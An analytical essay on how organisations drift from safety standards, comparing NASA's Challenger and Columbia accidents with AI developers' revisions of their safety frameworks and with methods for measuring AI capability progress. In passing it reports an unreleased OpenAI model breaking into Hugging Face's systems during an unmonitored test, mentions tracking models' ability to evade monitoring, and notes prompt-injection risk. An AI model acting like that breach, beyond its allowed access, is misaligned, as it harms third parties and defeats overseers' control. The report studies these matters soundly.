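Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in sections, and two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, sealed each joint. One ring was a backup for the other. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage either ring, so any erosion was a departure from the design.

Vaughan's account has four steps. Engineers find damage they did not expect. They work out a cause, perhaps make a repair, and calculate that the joint is still safe. When the shuttle flies again and returns, they take this as confirmation. They then expect some damage, and the next time they find it, they ask whether it is worse than the damage they have already accepted.

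The presidential commission that investigated the accident published the O-ring record in 1986. Four flights show how the standard widened.

| Launch | Damage | Technical explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Gas had come through holes in a protective putty | Flights continued, and the next one showed no damage |
| February 1984 | Two main rings eroded, by up to 0.040 inches | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing | NASA approved the next flight knowing that rings might erode |
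| January 1985 | Gas got past the main ring in two joints | Florida had just had record cold, and the joints were at 53°F (12°C) | The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, said it could happen again but was acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring eroded by 0.171 inches and did not seal, and its backup eroded by 0.032 inches | The main ring had probably never sealed, and the leak test had missed this | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint in July, then waived it for every later flight |

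The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the maximum that engineers had calculated the year before. They blamed a fault in that joint, so they did not conclude that the calculation was wrong for the others.

Vaughan argues that the warnings were much harder to read at the time than they seem now. A flight with little or no damage often followed a worse one, which suggested that a repair had worked. The most alarming damage happened in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold. Once erosion was common, it looked like a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Every mission also had problems with many other parts.

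NASA had reasoned that a ring would fail only if erosion went three times as deep as it had so far, which gave a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

Safe flights are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Challenger's last launch came after 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 79% (0.99²⁴). At 1 in 25, it would still have been about 38%. The safe record therefore favoured the lower risk by only about two to one.

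On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the joints colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

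The discussion that evening had concentrated on flights with damage. When the commission counted all the flights, it found damage on all four with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights having damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Concentrating on the damaged flights was a mistake that did not require anyone to lower a standard, so normalization of deviance does not explain the whole decision.

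### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later, the damaged shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, and seven more people died.

NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The foam that fatally damaged Columbia came from a part of the tank that had shed foam on at least six earlier flights. In October 2002, a piece from there struck a booster. Managers ordered a study but let two more shuttles launch before it was finished. Shortly after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

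Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, reports that the board looked systematically for differences between the organisational causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents and found few. In both cases everyone at NASA knew about the problem, but senior reviewers had to rely on the project engineers' analysis, and each approval helped justify the next. NASA stopped flying when a threat was obvious, as with a cracked fuel duct. It did not stop to fully analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because it had schedules to meet and needed funding from Congress every year.

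After Challenger, the commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at each space centre still depended on money from the activities they were supposed to check.

### Did managers believe it was safe?

Vaughan argued that both engineers and managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly, but many people preferred a simpler explanation of Challenger, in which managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk apparently "because they got away with it the last time", and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, rejected the comparison because the engineering analysis and the safe flights had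 convinced both groups of the shuttle's safety.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that this explanation understated the role of power. Thiokol's engineers objected on the evening before the launch and managers overruled them, so it is hard to attribute the final decision to a belief that everyone shared. Normalization explains the years of accepted erosion fairly well, but Perrow's objection is strongest for that last decision.

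Both of Vaughan's cases ended in disaster. The shuttle flew with many other faults that never caused an accident, and some organisations must have relaxed rules that were too strict. Without counting those cases, nobody can say how often accepting a departure from a rule leads to harm.

A shifting baseline is a different problem. The young fisheries scientists Pauly described did not know how many fish there had once been. NASA's engineers had the design requirements in writing and had measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, so showing them the old figures would not have helped much. Erosion of 0.053 inches surprised them in 1981, but by 1984 the same amount was comfortably within the limit.

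### Trusting AI because nothing has gone wrong

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies and their customers were repeating NASA's mistake. Willison (2025) quotes his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when someone is trying to manipulate them, so a careful company would not trust their output by default. Yet more and more systems let that output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, and Rehberger argues that companies therefore mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time".

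Willison had also long worried that people might not care about the risk unless someone could point to a headline-grabbing attack that had caused real economic harm. He added that an organisation can relax its standards for a while before anything goes wrong.

Rehberger is right that past success is poor evidence here. If an AI assistant handles 10,000 ordinary requests safely, its owner learns something about ordinary requests but almost nothing about how it would behave under attack. Past success is even poorer evidence than it was for the shuttle, because attackers deliberately look for the conditions in which a system fails, while the cold weather that threatened the boosters came by chance.

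Showing that a particular company has drifted is harder. Models make fewer ordinary mistakes than they used to, so less checking may be reasonable for some tasks. Other companies were careless from the start and never had a stricter practice to drift from. A company could defend itself by showing that it tested its system against simulated attacks before removing a human check, and that the results justified the change.

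### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Large AI developers can also reinterpret or replace their written standards. Since 2023, several have published *safety frameworks*, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given threshold. They have revised these frameworks repeatedly as their models have improved.

In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk in every category was "medium" or lower after safeguards. It later rated GPT-4o and o1 medium on persuasion, so a rating one step higher would have blocked their release.

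OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) moved persuasion outside the framework. The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI cited new criteria when it stopped tracking persuasion. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which criterion persuasion had failed. A harm that builds up slowly and that people can still correct would fail the last one, so the framework could exclude some of the risks people are most likely to overlook.

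Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Mowshowitz was more critical in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, and OpenAI had not even kept it on its secondary list of risks to research. OpenAI later brought the risk back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where harmful manipulation is one of four areas with risk tiers. That makes it harder to argue that the risk was too vague to assess.

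### Anthropic revises its promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its versions since September 2023, so its changes are unusually easy to check. The first version required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished an evaluation three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing.

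By March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer found this concerning because no other developer they reviewed had mentioned such financial planning.

The next change came on 14 May 2025, just before Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" security standard took effect. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing the company's more dangerous models. It had made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen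 if users got around the safeguards than if an employee stole the model.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 rules. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to Anthropic lowering the standard at the last minute. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but it does not depend on any new finding, so the company could have made it long before the deadline.

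The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else.

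Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: governments had not acted as it had hoped, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory trials finished. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence.

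Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

### A threshold that OpenAI said it had crossed

The April 2025 framework also had a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If a model reached it, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

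They became necessary sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, because most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. It also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which took about 20% more computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

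OpenAI did not redefine the threshold to put Astra below it, although normalization of deviance would predict that. But it had not specified the safeguards in advance, so it had to decide how much protection was enough when it already had a model it wanted to release.

Another cause of the rewrite was an incident during a test, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, by its own account, it had underestimated what the model could do. If so, OpenAI failed to recognise a capability, whereas NASA knew about the erosion and accepted it. The breach prompted stricter monitoring, which partly answers Willison's question about whether anyone would care.

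### Drift or learning?

The early thresholds were guesses, so companies had good reason to revise them as they learned more. Some revisions made the rules stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, and in April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But several rules were loosened just before they would have applied, and although competition gives a company a reason to want looser rules, it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller.

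Loosening a rule can also be a deliberate response to pressure rather than normalization. NASA's managers believed that the shuttle was still safe, whereas Anthropic said publicly in February 2026 that it was promising less than before, partly because of what its competitors might do. Critics can at least see that decision and argue with it.

Outsiders usually cannot tell what a company's managers believe, but they can check several things that it does.

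| What to check | Sign of learning | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer changes the rule before it has test results for the model affected | The change comes after those results, or just before the rule would apply |
| Reason | A new finding about the danger, which would also persuade someone with nothing to gain | Cost, competition, or the fact that nothing bad has happened yet |
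| Direction | Some changes make the rules harder to meet | Nearly all of them make the rules easier to meet |
| The old rule | The developer reports whether its new model would have met the old rule | The developer reports only whether the model meets the new one |

The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change looks bad, and the stated reason for it is not based on a new finding. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is harder to judge. No model had publicly received the rating that would have blocked its release, but several had been rated one step below it.

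The timing of a rule change can also mislead people about the reason for it. A developer may change a rule early because unpublished results show that a model will soon reach the threshold. A late change can be an honest correction, since people often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close to it.

Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other conditions, AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. On 8 July 2026, it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue without speeding up. The wording could therefore decide whether a future model crosses the threshold. If Anthropic reports how such a model measures against both the old and new wording,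 outsiders will be able to see how much difference the revision made.

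## Which measurements keep a fixed reference over time?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled. Checking that requires a measure that doesn't shift as the models improve, so part of the comparison has to stay the same. The fixed part could be the tasks, the older models that new ones compete against, the graders, or the scale on which researchers report results.

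All of these measurements can drift. Test questions leak onto the internet, and new models learn the answers. A company withdraws an old model that people used for comparison. Graders come to expect more, as Arena voters did when they judged frozen models. Researchers recalculate a scale, which changes the scores of models that are themselves unchanged.

### The same test for old and new models

The simplest method is to give old and new models the same questions and mark all the answers the same way. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) did this in July with 615 questions from 238 business school cases. In one question, the model must advise a hospital's chief medical officer on whether to promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit the hospital's collaborative culture. An AI model marked each answer against a checklist based on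 the instructor's solution.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo met 63.9% of the checklist items on average, GPT-4.1 met 80.7%, GPT-5 met 84.9% and GPT-5.4 met 87.2%. Across these four models, which span roughly two years, the share of answers that met every item rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. The newest model still missed at least one item in more than half its answers.

The gains shrank with each release. Patel and colleagues expected this as scores neared the ceiling, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the gains also shrink in the ability units used earlier, from about 0.9 to 0.3 and then 0.2. However, the releases were not evenly spaced, and some checklist items may be unreasonable, which would put the real ceiling below 100%. Even taking the best of three leading models' answers to each question would have given a score of only 92.8%.

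The automatic grader may be a weak point, so three trained people checked it by writing their own checklists for some of the questions and marking answers without seeing its scores. But answers gain marks only for including what is on the checklist and lose none for false statements about anything else, so a model that wrote more could score higher without being more reliable.

A fixed test can also miss progress in abilities it does not cover. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on the business cases, and the much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. A manager who saw only those scores would conclude that the larger model was no more capable.

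In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could keep a favourite task out of the experiment, as programmers had in METR's earlier trial. But a different task might have given a very different speedup.

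### Leaked questions and retired models

Suppose an old model and a new one would each answer 60% of a test's questions correctly, but the new model's training data included the answers to a quarter of them. The new model gets that quarter right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 70%, ten points higher than the old model, even though it is no better.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe signs of such memorisation in SWE-bench, the test of real software problems. Given only a description of a fault, models correctly named the file that contained it far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. Business cases are less exposed because publishers sell them under licence. Patel and colleagues found no word-for-word copies in the large public collections of training text but could not check the private data that AI companies use.

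Fresh questions prevent leaks into training data, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a new model's score on them isn't comparable to an old model's score on last year's test. Giving the fresh questions to the old models too solves this problem. Ivanov did this with 19 downloadable models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, testing how well they predicted text newer than their training data.

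Researchers can retest old models only while those models still run. Patel and colleagues compared four OpenAI models over time because they had reliable access to them, so their trend describes one company's products. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers. Researchers can regrade a retired model's saved answers with a new grader, but they cannot ask the model new questions.

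A benchmark's record can also end because companies stop reporting their scores on it. Understanding AI notes that this happened to MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped improving.

### How an index joins different tests

A *capability index* such as Epoch's can continue when individual tests become too easy, because it combines many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve:

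score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the earlier S-curve with an adjustable slope. The researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models had scores on only some of the benchmarks.

Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. To keep the example simple, both tests have a slope of 1.

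| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | Not tested | 50% | 4 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. The old model scored 50% on that test, which means its ability equals the test's difficulty and is also 0. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, which puts its ability two units above the difficulty, at 2. It scored 12% on the hard test, which puts its ability two units below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 4. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4.

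The old and new models both scored 50%, so their scores alone would suggest no progress. The middle model's scores show that the second test was much harder. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test and the old one 2% on the hard test, and researchers could check both predictions.

The estimate depends entirely on the middle model's two scores. If leaked questions had raised its score on the hard test from 12% to 27%, the test would seem one unit easier and the new model one unit weaker. Leaked questions usually make progress look larger, but here they would make it look smaller. In a real index, many models take several tests each, so one distorted score affects the estimates less.

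### What the indexes show about the pace

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by an average of about 0.6 units a year on the paper's scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On Epoch's public index, which uses larger numbers, the best score has recently risen by 16.6 points a year, according to the trend Ivanov cites. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. This score was above the trend, though Mantell and Stewart caution that it is only one data point.

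In September, Lee had reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points lower than in November. Epoch changed its statistical method between the two reports, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The change moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it may not account for the whole difference. Comparing Fable's November score with Astra's September score would give Fable a lead of eight points instead of five, so comparisons should use scores from the same edition of the index. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

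A single number hides differences between skills. Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematics tests in September but 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index also cannot correct a fault that all its tests share. If companies train models to do well on benchmarks in general, every score will rise, and so will the index.

Index scores can reveal a change in the pace of AI progress sooner than impressions can. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulations assumed a sudden change, and a gradual one would be harder to detect.

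In the real data, the index began rising faster in April 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this was mainly because OpenAI sped up. The pace of Anthropic's models did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If so, each company may have sped up once, perhaps by learning to train reasoning models at scale, and the later change need not mean that AI had started to accelerate its own development. The data for each company are sparse, so this alternative explanation is plausible but not established.

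Google DeepMind has its own index. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the index had risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. A steady trend at one company doesn't rule out faster progress at others, or show how fast that company would have progressed without AI's help. Outsiders can't recalculate an internal index, so they have to trust that its tests and scoring have stayed comparable.

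### Measuring tasks by human time

To calculate time horizons, METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

On the curve from the earlier section, the chance of success is horizon/(horizon + task length), so a model with a four-hour horizon would complete half of all four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Margondai and colleagues also give a ratio of roughly four. Neither horizon means that a model can work unsupervised for that long, since even at its 80% horizon it would fail one task in five.

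METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold when it doubled every seven months.

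If the working week refers to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the corresponding 80% horizon would be around ten hours. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030.

The new results also count against the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to earlier time horizons. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, which their fit placed in June 2025, but the horizon has kept doubling every few months.

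METR's measure and Epoch AI's index both show that progress sped up in 2024, but they differ on exactly when and by how much. Epoch AI estimates a 40% speedup in October from METR's data and a 90% speedup in April from its own index. Because the two methods use different scales, the shared result is some evidence that the speedup is not an artifact of either one, though its size is less certain.

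### When models outlast the longest tasks

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and a model completes 16 of the 20 tasks of that length. On the same curve, its 50% horizon is 64 hours, four times the length of the longest tasks it attempted. If it had completed one more task, the estimate would be 91 hours, and with one fewer it would be 48. A slightly flatter or steeper curve would also change the estimate a lot. For the strongest models, the horizon can therefore depend on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

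The remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's update includes some that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, but estimated times are weaker evidence than measured ones. The people being timed also have to work without AI, or the times used to measure AI would shrink as AI improved. METR earlier had trouble finding programmers willing to do that, which suggests that new timings will become harder to collect.

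Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a long task may consist of many easy steps and a short decision may need good judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week, measured mostly on tasks with answers a computer can check, does not mean AI can do everything an employee does in a week.

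### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that uses no test questions at all. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity* describes how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a *token*, and researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

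loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its average loss (also called log-perplexity) is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

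Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is useful for this because it takes longer to reach a ceiling than a benchmark score does, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit based only on computing power would miss.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability, so this does not mean AI was improving seven times faster.

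Loss is measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, so it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Although its text and formula stayed the same, the measure missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025, a period when reasoning models arrived and Epoch's index sped up.

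### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that models with similar loss can differ in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives some of his figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

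The second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

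Ivanov's results give a rough idea of how much capping perplexity could slow progress. Among the 19 downloadable models, scores on Epoch's index still rose 6.9 points a year at equal perplexity, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace, and it might do less because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

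Comparing models from different companies is even harder because they divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If a passage has a total loss of 300, a model that splits it into 250 tokens has an average loss of 1.2, while one that splits it into 200 has 1.5, although both predict the passage equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. But OpenAI and Anthropic also use different private texts, so researchers can compare only the shapes of their curves, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

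The choice of text may distort the trend at a single company too. OpenAI's test text is computer code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the sudden bend in OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov's results changed little when he used web pages instead of code, which is somewhat reassuring.

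Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve as much attention as model performance.

### Choosing an instrument

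The best choice depends on which error someone wants to correct.

| Instrument | What stays fixed | What can drift | Error it helps to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test, such as the business cases | Questions, checklist and grader | Questions leak, scores reach the ceiling, old models disappear | Overlooking a change because each step was small |
| Same task with an older or newer model, as in METR's pilot | Task, working time and older model | Participants' skills change, the company retires the older model | Judging each new model against rising expectations |
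| Capability index | A common scale, linked by models that took several tests | The mix of tests changes, researchers recalculate scores | Mistaking a full test, or a low score on a harder one, for stalled progress |
| Time horizon | Human working time | Different people do the timing, estimates replace timings for long tasks | Expecting compounding growth to follow a straight line |
| Perplexity | Test text and formula | Token sizes change, companies game the measure, more learning happens after pretraining | Mistaking full benchmarks for a halt in pretraining progress |

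The time horizon helps with straight-line forecasts because METR reports its growth as a doubling time.

Each of these instruments will eventually need new tasks, new comparison models or a new scale. The example with two tests suggests how to replace one without losing the trend. Researchers should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while and publish both sets of scores before dropping the old version. If a company switches to a harder test without this overlap, it may not be able to tell whether a low score comes from a weaker model or the harder test.

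## What makes an organisation act on a slow trend?

An organisation can chart a trend accurately for years without deciding what to do about it. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat found only on that Australian island. Surveys showed a marked decline in the 1990s, and by 2005 its numbers had fallen by more than 80%. In 2006, scientists urged the environment minister to catch the remaining bats and breed them in captivity. According to *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012), the government did not agree until 1 July 2009, about six months after researchers had warned that as few as 20 bats were left. In August, researchers found only one bat, which they failed to catch and last recorded on 26 August.

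The orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species, had a recovery team that included both experts and government agencies. In March 2010, the team's analysis suggested that the parrot would be extinct in the wild within three to five years. Within a day of the team's decision to act, people were catching young birds to strengthen the captive population. Martin and colleagues attribute the different responses to the parrot and the bat mainly to authority, because the people who knew most about the bat had no power to make decisions. However, they compared only two species, both of which they had helped to manage. The parrot also already had a captive population, which made quick action easier.

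Lindenmayer and two co-authors (2013) found 34 cases in which people had monitored a species until it disappeared from an area or went extinct. They also read 122 Australian recovery plans, and only five named a trigger point at which managers would have to intervene. The pipistrelle's plan was one of the five, but when managers reached its trigger point, the action the plan required was to change the bat's legal status from "endangered" to "critically endangered".

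### Thresholds with a decision attached

AI developers use safety frameworks to try to agree in advance on how they will act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine specified when the company would test its models, and eight set conditions for halting development. The companies differed widely on when to test.

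| Developer | When it tests | What brings a test forward or adds one |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Every three months | A sixfold increase in performance, with computing power as a rough guide |
| Microsoft | At least every six months, and before release | Signs of leading-edge capability in the first, quicker test |
| Anthropic (policy replaced in February 2026) | After six months of accumulated improvements to a model | A fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as extra computing power |
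| Google DeepMind | Before a model's first public release | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
| Magic | At the end of a training run | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which obliges it to set up full tests for dangerous capabilities |

A threshold also needs a fixed reference point. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools already on the market, every release would raise the baseline for the next one, and a long series of small increases in danger might never cross the threshold.

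The trigger has to come early enough for the company to respond. Suppose a model that scored 190 on a capability index would need new safeguards. The company tests every six months, and the safeguards take three months to build. If scores rise by 16.6 points a year, as the top scores on Epoch's index recently have, a model could gain about 12 points in those nine months. The company should therefore start work at about 177. If progress became twice as fast, it would have to start at about 165. The trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. In Lindenmayer's example, a population seems to have fallen by 30%, but there may be a 40% chance that it has really fallen by more than half.

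Someone has to be responsible for the measurement and the rule. At OpenAI, an internal safety group approves the description of the danger on which each threshold is based. Anthropic's earlier policy assigned one named officer to make sure the company carried it out. All twelve policies reasonably allow for revision, but a company that can change a threshold on its own can also loosen it just before it applies, as some rules were loosened in the past.

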